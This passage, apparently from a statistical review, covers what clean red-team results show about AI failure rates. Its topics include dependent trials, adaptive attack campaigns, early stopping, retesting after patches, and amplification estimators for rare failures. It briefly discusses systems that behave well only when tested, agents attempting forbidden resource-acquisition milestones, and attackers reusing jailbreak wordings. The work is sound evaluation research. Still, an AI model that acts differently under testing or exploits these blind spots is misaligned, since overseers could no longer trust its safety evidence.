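Salako and Muhammad agree that these priors are not the assessor's actual beliefs, which consist only of the stated constraints. They call it misguided to complain that a result is too conservative, because the method can be only as pessimistic as those constraints allow. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), they add that the assessor "could have held" the worst prior before testing, since it contradicts none of those constraints. Anyone who finds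 that prior absurd should say which part is absurd and give evidence against it.

This is a good defence of the method as a stress test but a weaker defence of the final figure. Suppose the second reactor assessor keeps the 5% doubt and λ at 1, but spreads the doubt over all failure rates in proportion to the prior instead of placing it just above the limit. Confidence then peaks at 92% after about 32,000 clean trials and falls back towards 63%, where it began. Confidence still rises and then falls under this much more natural prior, but it no longer falls to zero.

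The fall to zero also requires λ to be exactly 1. If the assessor can rule out values above 0.99, worst-case confidence drops to about 37% after a million clean trials but recovers to 99.9% after ten million. A confidence near zero is therefore best read as a sign that the assessor has not ruled out a common cause for all the passes, and it is a poor estimate of how likely the system is to be bad.

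The method can also be too optimistic, because its guarantee holds only for the statistical model and evidence that go into it. Salako and Muhammad discuss Peter Popov's comparison of two analyses of a self-driving car. A conservative analysis that ignored the car's different operating modes did not always give a more cautious answer than an ordinary Bayesian analysis that included them. Salako and Muhammad accept this, but reply that the conservative analysis would always have been more cautious if it had also included the modes.

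They also replace Klotz's model with one that has three outcomes: a correct decision, a false alarm and a missed danger. With a limit of one failure in 100, confidence again rises and then falls to zero whenever there is some doubt about independence, so the pattern doesn't depend on the details of Klotz's model.

### What would carry over to red-team trials

These papers concern reactors and cars, so applying them to attacks on AI systems is an inference. The formulas are the easiest part to apply. Suppose the team that was 80% sure of a rate of at most 0.1% also assigns a 5% probability to positive dependence between trials. After 300 clean trials, its worst-case confidence that the rate is below 1% is 91%, compared with 98.4% when independence was certain. That confidence peaks at about 325 clean trials, then falls to 86% after 1,000 and 45% after 3,000.

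The 5% is a guess, and another team might choose 1% or 20%. It is more useful to calculate the highest probability of positive dependence that still lets a team make its claim. For the same team to be 95% confident after 300 clean trials, it must put that probability at no more than 2.3%. Readers can then decide whether the testers had good enough reasons to put it that low.

Klotz's model fits most red-team records poorly. It links each trial to the previous one, but trials in a prompt family are related regardless of the order in which the team runs them. A model based on prompt families would agree with Klotz's only when all trials are independent or all share one outcome. The worst-case results for clean records depend mainly on the second case, so they should apply to prompt families better than anything Klotz's model implies about moderate dependence.

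Trials in a red-team test could also be perfectly dependent. The judge might miss every failure, the testing software might never deliver the attack to the model, or every prompt might use a trick that the developer has already blocked. More trials of the same kind cannot reveal any of these problems. A control run, in which the team uses the same attacks, software and judge on a system it knows to be vulnerable, can reveal the first two. If the control run produces failures, the team has a reason to reduce its doubt, but if it produces none, the 300 clean trials on the real target provide almost no evidence. Detecting the third problem requires different attacks, because a trick that this developer has blocked may still work on the control system.

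## Adaptive attackers, early stopping and retesting after a fix

Skilled attackers rarely write all their prompts in advance, though a red team could have done so for the 300 in the running example. They read each reply, drop the ideas that didn't work and build on the ones that drew a partial answer. Teams also stop when the results look good, and when they find a failure, the developer fixes it and the team tests again.

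### One campaign is one trial

Suppose an attacker sends 100 messages and chooses each one after reading the last reply. Let hⱼ be the chance that message j produces a failure, given that the earlier messages did not. A fallible system gets through the whole campaign with probability

P(clean campaign) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h₁₀₀).

If every hⱼ equals the same θ, the system's chance of surviving all 100 messages is (1 − θ)^100. When an attacker learns, the hⱼ differ, and the number of messages is a poor guide to the chance of survival. Two tests can both record 0 failures in 100 attempts even though the system was much more likely to survive one than the other. One attacker might get nowhere for 50 messages and then have a 5% chance of success with each of the other 50, which leaves the system an 8% chance of surviving. Another might spend all 100 messages on variations of a trick that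 the system already blocks, and the system would almost certainly survive.

Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over. Counting each message as a trial multiplies n by the number of messages in the campaign, and Kaur thinks this is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formulas in their own favour.

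If the 300 attempts were really three campaigns of 100, the uniform alternative gives a Bayes factor of 4 instead of 301. The factor of 4 is evidence that no campaign of this kind ever succeeds, which is a much more demanding claim than the one the 301 supports, that no single message succeeds. The uniform alternative also ignores how good the attackers are.

### Elicitation rates

To take the attackers' skill into account, Kaur uses two elicitation rates. The first, q₁, is the probability that a campaign produces a failure in an unsafe system, and the second, q₀, is the probability that it does so in an acceptably safe one. For n clean campaigns,

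BF01 = [(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)]^n.

Kaur's illustrative rates give these results:

| Rate for unsafe systems, q₁ | Rate for safe systems, q₀ | Clean campaigns | Bayes factor for "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 | 729 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 7.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | any number | 1 |

Kaur measures evidence in bits (the base-2 logarithm of the Bayes factor). If a campaign has a 0.9 chance of finding a failure under one hypothesis and a 0.1 chance under the other, one clean campaign gives 3.17 bits of evidence for the second hypothesis. If the chances are 0.9 and 0.85, five clean campaigns together give only 2.92 bits. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to give 3.17 bits of evidence for a failure rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%.

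An attack success rate measures only how often a procedure works on the systems its designers tried. If a procedure breaks nine in ten unsafe systems and also nine in ten safe ones, its failure on a new system is no evidence that the system is safe.

Kaur's "safe" system can still fail sometimes, but the zero-failure claim rules out any failure, so q₀ is 0 if the judge raises no false alarms. One clean campaign at q₁ = 0.9 then gives a Bayes factor of 10. But the 0.9 is much harder to defend here, because H1 includes every system that can fail at all, even one that attackers would break in only one campaign in a million. The factor of 10 applies only against systems about as weak as those on which the attackers succeeded 90% of the time.

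### Positive controls

To measure q₁, the team needs a positive control, a system it already knows to be unsafe. The control run in the previous section checked whether the attacks arrived and the judge worked. Here the team also counts how many campaigns succeed. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish this count, and argues that nobody can judge how much evidence a clean result provides without it.

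A small control leaves q₁ uncertain, and the uncertainty is costly. Suppose that nine of ten campaigns succeed against the control. If every value of q₁ was equally likely beforehand, its distribution is now Beta(10, 2). The probability that a similarly unsafe system survives three campaigns is

(2 × 3 × 4)/(12 × 13 × 14) = 0.011,

so three clean campaigns give a factor of 91 in favour of zero. Treating q₁ as exactly 0.9 would have given 1,000. If none of the ten control campaigns had succeeded, three clean campaigns against the real target would give only 1.3.

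The rate for safe systems is harder to measure, because the team would need a system it already knows is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit on q₀ when no estimate is available. This gives a lower limit on the evidence, so any error is on the cautious side.

A control also has to react to the attacks as the target would. Some systems may behave well only when someone is testing them. Such a system produces a clean record with probability 1, as does a system that never fails, so BF01 between the two is 1 after any number of trials or campaigns. If H1 assigns probability w to systems like this, no clean record can produce a Bayes factor above 1/w. With w at 5% and the uniform alternative for the rest, 300 clean trials give a Bayes factor of about 19 instead of 301, and it approaches 20 as clean trials accumulate. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026)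 proves that when behaviour depends on a hidden condition that is rare in tests and common in use, no tester who sees only inputs and outputs can reliably estimate the risk in use.

### What an attacker keeps after an unsuccessful attempt

Many dangerous tasks have several steps, and testers often examine the steps separately. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, ask what such a test implies about a long campaign. In their setting, an AI agent tries to complete a forbidden task, such as acquiring resources for itself, by passing a series of milestones in order. The testers place the agent in a prepared state just before each milestone and let it try several times. A response is clean if the agent does not get past the milestone.

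In 2024, Phuong and colleagues reported that two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models each made ten unguided attempts at each of four milestones, and none succeeded. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts an agent with this record could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. They require 97.5% confidence, so they rule out any milestone success probabilities that would have given less than a 2.5% chance of a record with no successes.

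Among the milestone probabilities that the record does not rule out, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is highest when each has the same success probability p. Setting the probability of 40 clean responses to 2.5% gives

(1 − p)^40 = 0.025, so p = 8.8%.

If every unsuccessful attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row to complete the task. Any four consecutive attempts all succeed with probability at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. B attempts contain B − 3 such runs, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3)/16,600. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. The bound counts outcomes with more than one successful run multiple times, and a computer-assisted proof that avoids some of this double counting extends the limit to 185.

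If the agent keeps its progress, it needs four successes, which don't have to be consecutive. The worst case under this rule is an equal chance of success at each milestone. The chance of finishing is then 0.8% within ten attempts and 1.2% within eleven, so the same record covers only ten attempts. With 169 attempts and an 8.8% chance at each milestone, such an agent would finish more than 99.9% of the time.

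The difference grows with the number of attempts. To cover a million attempts with a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about 1,200 clean responses if the attacker loses all progress and about 16 million if the attacker keeps all of it. An attacker who learns is closer to the second case, because they can save a wording that gets past a model's first refusal and start from there the next day.

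All of these limits depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. The success rates that testers measure from prepared states must be at least as high as the agent's chances in real use, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. The test does not check this assumption, which fails if the agent improves with practice, if it reaches states that the testers did not prepare, or if the outcomes of several attempts share a hidden cause. Suppose that everything the agent tries works in 1% of campaigns and nothing works in the rest. Separate tests of two milestones would each show a 1% success rate. Multiplying those rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both in two attempts, but the real chance is 1 in 100. The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot bypass a milestone, although finding ways to do so is a large part of an attacker's job.

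### Stopping when the record looks good

Suppose a team planned 1,000 trials but stopped after 300 because it had seen no failures. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that p-values lose their guarantees when researchers decide when to stop by looking at the data. The Bayes factor is still 301, because given the same 300 clean trials, the team was equally likely to stop whether H0 or H1 is true, so the stopping decision cancels from the ratio. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) extends the analysis to stopping rules that the analyst may not know.

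The stopping rule cancels out of the posterior only if the decision to stop depends solely on the recorded outcomes. A tester who ends a session because the replies are starting to weaken is acting on evidence of a coming failure, and the count of clean trials doesn't include that evidence. The order of the trials also matters, because a team that works through its prompts topic by topic and stops early has tested only the first topics.

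How often a fallible system reaches an impressive Bayes factor is a separate question. Under the uniform alternative, the factor reaches k when the first k − 1 trials are all clean, and the average probability of that is exactly 1/k. This agrees with Ville's inequality, a theorem that limits the chance of evidence against a true hypothesis ever reaching k to 1/k. But the average is over all the failure rates that H1 allows, and the chance for a particular low rate is far higher:

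| Bayes factor reached | Clean trials needed | Average chance, uniform alternative | Chance if θ is 1% | Chance if θ is 0.1% | Chance if θ is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 5% | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 99 | 1% | 37% | 91% | 99% |
| 301 | 300 | 0.33% | 4.9% | 74% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 999 | 0.1% | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

Checking the results after every trial does not raise any of these figures. One real failure sets the Bayes factor to 0, and no later trials in the same test can raise it again.

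De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, found a similar gap between averages and fixed values in simulations. They compared hypotheses about a new fertilizer's effect on wheat and stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1, or after 25 observations. The stated odds were accurate, with or without early stopping, when they drew the true effect from the prior. When they fixed the effect at one plausible value, the stated odds were slightly off for a fixed sample size and badly off with early stopping.

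In a red-team example, half of a large group of systems never fail, and we keep only the systems that reach a Bayes factor of 301. If the failure rates of the other half are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 99.7% of the systems we keep never fail, which matches the posterior. If the other half all have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, 57% of the systems we keep never fail.

De Heide and Grünwald explain that a Bayes factor test keeps its error rate under any stopping rule when the hypothesis it might wrongly reject is a single point. The zero-failure claim is a single point, so the theorem limits wrongful rejection of perfect systems. With a reliable judge, a perfect system would never be rejected anyway. The worrying mistake is accepting zero for a system that can fail. That means wrongly rejecting an alternative made up of many failure rates, which the theorem does not cover.

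Someone who really believes the uniform alternative can answer that the average over H1 is the right figure. De Heide and Grünwald accept this for people who would bet on their priors. They asked several Bayesians who use the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior whether they would take a bet that the prior makes favourable. It paid 11 cents if a rate was within 0.01 of 0 or 1, and cost a dollar if the rate was within 0.01 of one half. Most refused. A red team can similarly ask itself whether, if the system is fallible, the team would accept an even bet that the system fails on more than half of all trials. If not, the 1/k in the third column of the table is not the team's own estimate of the risk.

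Stopping at a threshold also limits how strong the evidence can get. In simulations in *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016), stopping once the Bayes factor passed 9 removed the very large values and left a spike around 9. A red team that stops at a Bayes factor of 20 will have run only 19 trials.

### Guarantees for an auditor who adapts

An average over a prior does not give a guarantee at every failure rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee for auditors who choose each test case after seeing earlier results and stop whenever they like. It tests two null hypotheses side by side. The "model's null" is that the system meets a required standard on every sufficiently large group of inputs. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's strategy will converge, within m attempts, on a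 group where the system falls short of that standard.

The method works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis under test, at odds that give no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. Statisticians call the running total an e-process. By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however the auditor picks the cases or decides when to stop.

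Suppose the standard is a failure rate of at most 1% in every group, and the auditor bets that the rate in the chosen groups is 5%. Each failure multiplies the money by 5 (0.05/0.01), and each pass by about 0.96 (0.95/0.99). One failure isn't enough to bring the money to 20, but three failures in 47 attempts are.

Passing an audit takes much longer than failing one. Zhou and colleagues prove that any test that limits wrongful passes to 5% will pass a good system before attempt m at most 5% of the time. An attack strategy that is about to find a weakness can produce the same clean record as one that never will, so an auditor who passed the system early would have to assume something about attempts not yet made.

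In their tests, evidence for a pass therefore starts to accumulate only at attempt m. With a budget of m = 300 and a standard of 1%, even the bet most favourable to a perfect system needs 299 clean attempts starting at attempt 300, or 598 attempts in all. With a standard of exactly zero, the money could never grow, because every clean attempt would multiply it by 1.

The pass also applies to only one strategy. It extends to the whole system only if that strategy is certain to find a weak group eventually whenever one exists. Zhou and colleagues prove this in the limit of an unlimited budget, and they warn against broad claims based on a weak auditor. When they planted a weakness in a simulated system's answers to chemistry questions, an auditor who knew where it was could expose it in as few as 15 to 25 observations, but audits that followed a plan fixed in advance frequently passed the faulty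 system. In all of their experiments, a weak group had to make up at least 5% of inputs, so they did not test for failures that only a few unusual prompts can trigger.

### What a failure costs after a fix

If the system fails on trial 120, the developer will usually fix the fault and ask for another test. A natural policy is to discard the earlier results and require the original number of failure-free trials again. This looks strict because the first 119 successes don't count.

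Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, show that this policy can be too lenient. They considered a reactor protection system that must have a failure rate below one in a thousand, with 99% confidence. Under a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 clean demands. If a failure occurs, they keep the whole record and assume that the fix has changed nothing. The number of further clean demands then depends on when the failure came:

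| First failure | Further clean demands needed |
|---|---|
| Demand 1 | 6,634 |
| Demand 1,000 | 5,635 |
| Demand 2,033 | 4,602 |
| Demand 4,602 | 2,033 |

An early failure is evidence that the whole system is less reliable, and restarting the count discards that evidence. Littlewood and Wright also point out that a system with any failure rate below 1 will eventually pass a test if it can retake it without limit, even if nobody fixes anything.

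In the table, oddly, a late failure makes the second test shorter than the first. Littlewood and Wright prefer a requirement about future performance, such as a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all be clean. This also takes 4,602 clean demands at first, but one failure raises the total to 9,229. Even if the failure comes on the last demand, the second test takes 4,627 demands, slightly more than the first.

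Salako and Muhammad repeated this calculation with the worst priors that fit an assessor's partial beliefs. For one set of beliefs, the total is 52,320 demands after a single failure and 245,460 after nine, compared with 46,239 under the uniform prior. For some other sets of beliefs, no number of clean demands is enough once a failure has occurred.

Littlewood and Wright admit that assuming a fix changed nothing isn't the worst case, though it sounds pessimistic. A repair can introduce a new fault that is more serious than the old one, and their model leaves this out.

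### Which earlier trials still count

The failure showed that θ was above 0, so if the patched system has the same θ, the Bayes factor for the zero-failure claim stays at 0 however many clean trials follow. Claiming that the patched system never fails therefore requires treating it as a different system with its own failure rate, and then deciding what can be inferred about that rate from the old trials.

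Whether clean trials from before a fix still count depends on what the fix could have changed. A hard-coded filter that can only replace an answer with a refusal cannot turn a clean answer into a harmful one. The 119 clean trials before the failure would therefore have been clean with the filter in place, and the team can keep them as evidence about the patched system. Retraining can change the model's answer to any prompt, so the old clean trials are then results for a different system. They can help in choosing a prior but do not belong in n.

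The failed trial should not count as a clean one just because the patched system now passes it. The developer designed the fix around that prompt, so a pass was likely whether or not the system has other faults. The same applies to any other prompts the developer used to build or tune the fix.

Repeating the attack that prompted the fix is still useful for checking that the fix did something. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a programming textbook, calculates how many clean runs are needed for software faults that appear only occasionally. If a fault makes 1% of runs fail, a programmer needs about 458 clean runs to be 99% confident that the fix has helped at all. If a more targeted test triggers the fault in 30% of runs, 13 are enough. A red team that has found a jailbreak should therefore refine it until it works often on the old version before trying it on the new one. If it works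 30% of the time on the old version, 13 clean attempts on the new one would be good evidence that the fix helped against that jailbreak, but almost no evidence that it helped against others.

A failure should also lower the prior probability that the next version is perfect. Suppose the team thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful, in which case 90% of its versions never fail, or careless, in which case only 10% never fail. The first version then has a 50% chance of being perfect. If the team finds a failure, and faults are equally easy to find whether the developer is careful or careless, the chance that the developer is careless rises to 90%. The chance that the next version is perfect is then only 18%.

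This makes little difference against the uniform alternative, where 300 new clean trials bring the probability of a zero failure rate to 98.5% instead of 99.7%. It matters more against Beta(1, 1000), the alternative for someone who expects failures to be rare, where the same trials bring the probability to 22% instead of 57%.

### Publishing only the last run

Suppose a team tests until the first failure, the developer patches the system, and they repeat this until a version passes 300 trials in a row. They then publish a report of "0 failures in 300 trials".

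If the patches do nothing and the true failure rate is 1%, each version has a 4.9% chance of passing. The team will eventually get a clean run, after an average of 19 failures in about 1,600 earlier trials. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the team has a 98% chance of getting one within three versions. In either case, a reader who sees only the last run and uses the uniform alternative will calculate a Bayes factor of 301. The Bayes factor from the full record would be 0, because the system has already failed and has not changed.

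A better analysis uses the probability of the report rather than the probability of the 300 trials. If the team was always going to keep patching and retesting until it had a clean run, a fallible system with a failure rate below 1 was certain to produce the same report eventually, even if the patches did nothing. The Bayes factor between a perfect system and one whose patches do nothing is then 1.

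Suppose instead that the team would have given up after R versions. With patches that do nothing, the probability of a clean report is

P(clean report) = 1 − [1 − (1 − θ)^300]^R.

If ten versions each have a failure rate of 1%, the probability that at least one passes 300 trials without a failure is 40%. A report of a clean run therefore favours a zero failure rate over 1% by a factor of 2.5, compared with 20.4 if only one version had been tested. Under the uniform alternative, testing ten versions instead of one reduces the factor from 301 to 103.

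These corrections assume the least helpful patches possible, and most real patches do better. A developer who fixed 19 separate faults may have a much safer system than the one it started with. But a history in which nothing improved can end in the same zero-failure claim. To tell the two apart, the reader needs the results for every version in order, including the number of trials, each failure, what the developer changed in response, and which later test prompts the developer had used to make that change. Nineteen failures with different causes suggest that the system has many more faults. If one jailbreak succeeded 19 times before a block stopped it, the results suggest a single fault that took a long time to fix.

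## Measuring failures too rare to see in direct testing

A system can pass 300 trials and still fail at a rate that a much longer test would measure. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 million responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model, to each of 20 ordinary prompts. When the prompt asked what "get sandbagged" means, the model used a particular swear word in 5.6 of every 100,000 responses, or about 2,800 times. A test of 300 responses to that prompt would find no use of the word 98% of the time.

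A far more serious failure can be just as easy to miss. When another prompt asked how to excel in life without being genetically gifted, Qwen3.5-0.8B directly encouraged the user to commit suicide in about 22 of every 100,000 responses, according to a judge model. A test of 300 responses would miss this 94% of the time, and a test of 2,000 would miss it 64% of the time.

Few teams can generate 50 million responses per prompt, especially from a large model. The methods in this section need fewer responses because they make the failure more frequent in a controlled way, measure that higher rate, and use it to estimate the rate in the original system.

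### Amplifying the failure

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, begin with an open model, Qwen3-8B, that they fine-tuned to complete one line of code securely. The line compares a secret token with one supplied by a user. The secure completion calls a library function designed for comparing secrets. The model fails if it instead writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret.

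The base model and the fine-tuned model each usually produce no failures in 2,000 runs. By the rule of three, that result puts a model's failure rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning lowered the rate. Measuring both rates directly took a few hundred thousand runs and confirmed that the fine-tuned model fails less often.

ALE gets its estimates by running the fine-tuning in reverse. For any two tokens that could come next, it sets

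odds at strength α = base odds × (base odds ÷ fine-tuned odds)^α.

A strength of −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the base model, and positive values move past the base model, away from the fine-tuned one. Suppose the odds of an insecure token are 1 to 10,000 in the fine-tuned model and 1 to 1,000 in the base model. The odds are then 1 to 100 at strength 1 and 1 to 10 at strength 2.

The next step is to choose a strength. The failure rate must be high enough to measure with few runs, but it levels off as it approaches 100%, and measurements taken there are poor predictors of the rates at lower strengths. ALE chooses the strength without scoring any outputs. It generates 128 responses at each of a range of strengths and calculates how far the amplified model's token probabilities have moved from the base model's. From this it estimates the range over which the logarithm of the failure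 rate rises linearly with strength, and it picks the highest strength in that range. In the example, the chosen strength was 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 runs (12%) failed.

### Two ways back to the original rate

The first way back is extrapolation, which needs the slope of the line as well as its height. The failure rate P is the sum of the probabilities of all failing texts, so its slope on a logarithmic scale is

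slope of log P = average, over failing texts, of the slope of log p(text).

The models' token probabilities give the slope for each failing text, so one batch of failures is enough to estimate both the rate and its slope. The estimate for the fine-tuned model, 5.5 steps below the measurement, is then

P(fine-tuned) = P(measured) × e^(−5.5 × slope).

Extrapolating this far makes the estimate very sensitive to small errors in the slope. A measured rate of 12% extrapolates to about 1 in 100,000 with a slope of 1.7, but to about 3 in 100,000 with a slope of 1.5. The estimate would also be wrong if the line curved, and the failures at one strength can't show whether it stays straight over the whole range.

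Reweighting, also called importance sampling, makes no assumption about a line. Each failing text from the amplified model counts as

p(text in the original model) ÷ p(text in the amplified model)

of a failure, and the estimate is the total divided by the number of runs. On average this gives exactly the right answer, provided that the amplified model can produce every failure the original can. A single batch may still be badly wrong.

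Suppose the original model fails in one form 2 times in 100,000 and in a second form 8 times in 100,000, for a total of 10 in 100,000. The amplified model produces the first form in 20% of runs but the second in only 1 run in 100,000. If testers run batches of 1,000, about 99 in every 100 batches will contain only the first form and give an estimate of about 2 in 100,000, which is five times too low. The other batch will contain the second form once and give an estimate of about 8 in 1,000, which is 80 times too high. Most teams that ran only one batch would therefore conclude that the system was safer than it is.

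### Accuracy against direct counts

Reichherzer and colleagues compared their extrapolated estimates with direct counts for 41 targets, each a particular failure in a particular model. The true rates were as low as a few in 100,000. They report that 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count, and that the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. Each estimate used 1,024 scored runs, plus the unscored search, which typically took between 1,700 and 2,900 runs. When they tested a larger set of 49 short-code targets directly, with 1,024 runs each, 30 showed no failures.

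The comparison includes only targets with at least five failures in the direct count, so it leaves out the targets with the rarest failures, where a red team would most like evidence. Eight other short-code targets had no failures even in the direct count, so the method's accuracy on them is unknown.

The worst errors came from 12 targets in which the model wrote a whole function and could fail in several forms:

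| Target | Direct count | Extrapolated estimate | Reweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption task, later checkpoint | 21 in 175,104 | 1.3 times too high | 77 times too low |
| Encryption task, earlier checkpoint | 20 in 5,120 | 5 times too high | 1.3 times too high |
| File-conversion task, step 8 of training | 5 in 50,000 | 1.2 times too low | 11 times too high |
| File-conversion task, step 9 of training | 8 in 100,000 | 8 times too low | 24 times too low |

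In the first row, none of the failing programs from the direct count appeared among the amplified failures, so reweighting had no relevant failures to use. Extrapolation did better there because it uses only the overall trend. A team that has not done the direct count can't tell which situation it is in, although a large gap between the two estimates is a warning.

For another pair of models, the chosen strength produced failures in 698 of 1,024 runs. Extrapolating from that strength would have overestimated one of the rates 71-fold. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half the runs fail, but the researchers added this rule after seeing the direct counts for that pair.

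The file-conversion task also shows how much the measured failure rate depends on the scoring rule. The task tests whether a function loads a file in a way that could let a malicious file run code. The 13 functions that failed in the last two rows of the table all used the safe loader, and failed only because they mishandled an error message. The rate of about 1 in 10,000 is therefore the rate of failing the test, not the rate of the vulnerability the test is meant to detect.

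### Rarer events and estimates of zero

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use reweighting for events as rare as one in a billion. They train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, and penalise it for moving too far from the original's token probabilities. The penalty is meant to stop the copy from producing the event in only one easy way.

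Most of their 319 events are the appearance of a particular word or word fragment in a short continuation, which is harmless. Adding up the probabilities the model assigns the word at each step, until it first appears, gives a precise reference rate even if the word never appears. For ten events with rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even after including the computation used to train the copy, Yang and colleagues found gains of more than 800-fold for events this rare. For a common event, with a rate of 2.6 in 1,000, training made the method use about 59 times as much computation as direct sampling.

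Sometimes such a method finds no failure and returns an estimate of exactly zero. Yang and colleagues give these estimates an infinite error, because they know the event can happen. This is a sensible warning but makes it impossible to average the errors. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty that stays finite. For a true rate θ and an estimate e, it is

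penalty = θ^(c−2) × ∫ from θ to e of (t − θ)/(t + ε)^c dt.

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when e is zero, and c sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At c = 1.5 the two are about equally bad, and the penalty for an estimate ten times too high or too low is about 3. With the ε that Parulekar and Liu use at this setting, the penalty for an estimate of zero rises with the true rate, from about 30 at one in a billion to about 3,400 at one in 100,000.

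Their own estimator works on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before choosing a token. In each round, it keeps the 40% of simulated activations that come closest to producing the target token and makes varied copies of them for the next round. Multiplying the fractions kept gives the estimated probability, which reaches one in a billion after about 23 rounds. On a one-layer model, its average penalty was 17 at c = 1.5, against 67 for the best rival. At c = 2, which penalizes underestimates more heavily, the rival's penalty was 8, against 670 for their estimator, because the rival's errors were mostly overestimates.

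The results also depend on the distribution assumed for the activations. On 12 targets from the hardest set of inputs, assuming a bell curve made 92% of the estimates at least 1,000 times too low, while assuming a distribution with much heavier tails made none of them that low. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as "not certified bounds", and they tested only models with one to four layers.

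### A less encouraging comparison

Xun and colleagues compared many ways of building a sampler that often produces a chosen behaviour, including special instructions, changes to the model's activations, and further training. They used 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour from their 50 million responses per prompt. No method both required little compute and reproduced the way the original model fails.

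This made the reweighted rates unreliable. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate is roughly

e^D ÷ (share of samples that show the behaviour),

where D measures how poorly the sampler covers the original model's failures. If D is 10 and 24% of samples show the behaviour, the estimate needs about 92,000 samples. Xun and colleagues used 960. Samplers that needed fewer than 960 had almost no typical bias, but the others mostly gave rates that were too low, and the shortfall grew with the number of samples needed.

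Ordinary fine-tuning on real examples of the behaviour was the most accurate method on average, with a typical error of about a factor of four. It used around four million model runs per task, about three million of which were direct samples from the original model. Even the rarest behaviour, at 1 in 100,000, would appear about 30 times in three million samples, and counting those cases would give its rate to within about 18%. Fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to estimate the rate of a failure, though the fine-tuned sampler is useful for generating more examples of it.

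ALE probably did better because its two models differed in exactly the behaviour it was measuring. A red team with only chat access cannot use ALE, since it needs the full token probabilities of both models.

All of these methods also need someone to specify the failure in advance, as a word, a pattern, a test or an instruction to a judge. They can't detect kinds of failure that the scoring rule leaves out. Most of the estimates are for fixed prompts, so the failure rate will be different if an attacker finds a better prompt.

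### Effect on the zero-failure claim

A failing text from an amplified model can refute the claim that the original model's failure rate is exactly zero. If the original model would produce that text with probability p, its failure rate on the same prompt is at least p. Suppose the amplified model produces three different failing texts for one prompt, which the original would produce with probabilities of 4, 3 and 1 in a million. The original's failure rate on that prompt is then at least 8 in a million, even if the amplified model missed other forms of the failure, and the Bayes factor for a rate of exactly zero is 0.

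This requires the probabilities to come from the system as people use it. If the sampling settings remove an improbable token, or a hard-coded block stops the action, a text that the amplified model produced may have a probability of exactly zero in the real system. That text then has zero weight in the estimate and doesn't refute the zero-failure claim. If a model samples from its full distribution and at least one possible text counts as a failure, the earlier argument from token probabilities already rules out a failure rate of exactly zero. The amplified measurement adds roughly how large the rate is.

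An extrapolated failure rate is evidence about the size of the true rate if the extrapolation's assumptions hold, but it cannot by itself refute the claim that the true rate is exactly zero. The formula multiplies a positive number by an exponential, so it gives a positive answer even for a system that cannot fail. For example, if a developer added a perfect block after the measurement, the extrapolation would still predict failures.

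An amplified test that finds no failures can support exact zero more strongly than a direct one. Suppose the rival hypothesis is a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and the team thinks there is an 80% chance that amplification would raise it to 1% and a 20% chance that it would do nothing. If a system that never fails would also pass the amplified test, 1,000 clean amplified runs give

BF01 = 1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.99^1000 + 0.2 × 0.99999^1000) ≈ 5.

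The same number of direct runs would give 1.01. More amplified runs would add almost nothing, because the remaining doubt is whether the amplification works on this failure. A positive control would reduce that doubt.

### Measured rates as the alternative

Very large or amplified tests can measure failure rates too low for ordinary tests to detect, and these rates can be used to specify H1. Xun and colleagues paired their 20 prompts with seven behaviours, which gives 140 rates for a single model. The table groups these rates by size. The last column assumes that the rates within each group are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

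| Measured rate | Number of pairs | Average chance of 300 clean responses |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 32 | over 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 38 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 22 | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 26 | 39% |
| Above 1 in 100 | 22 | under 1% |

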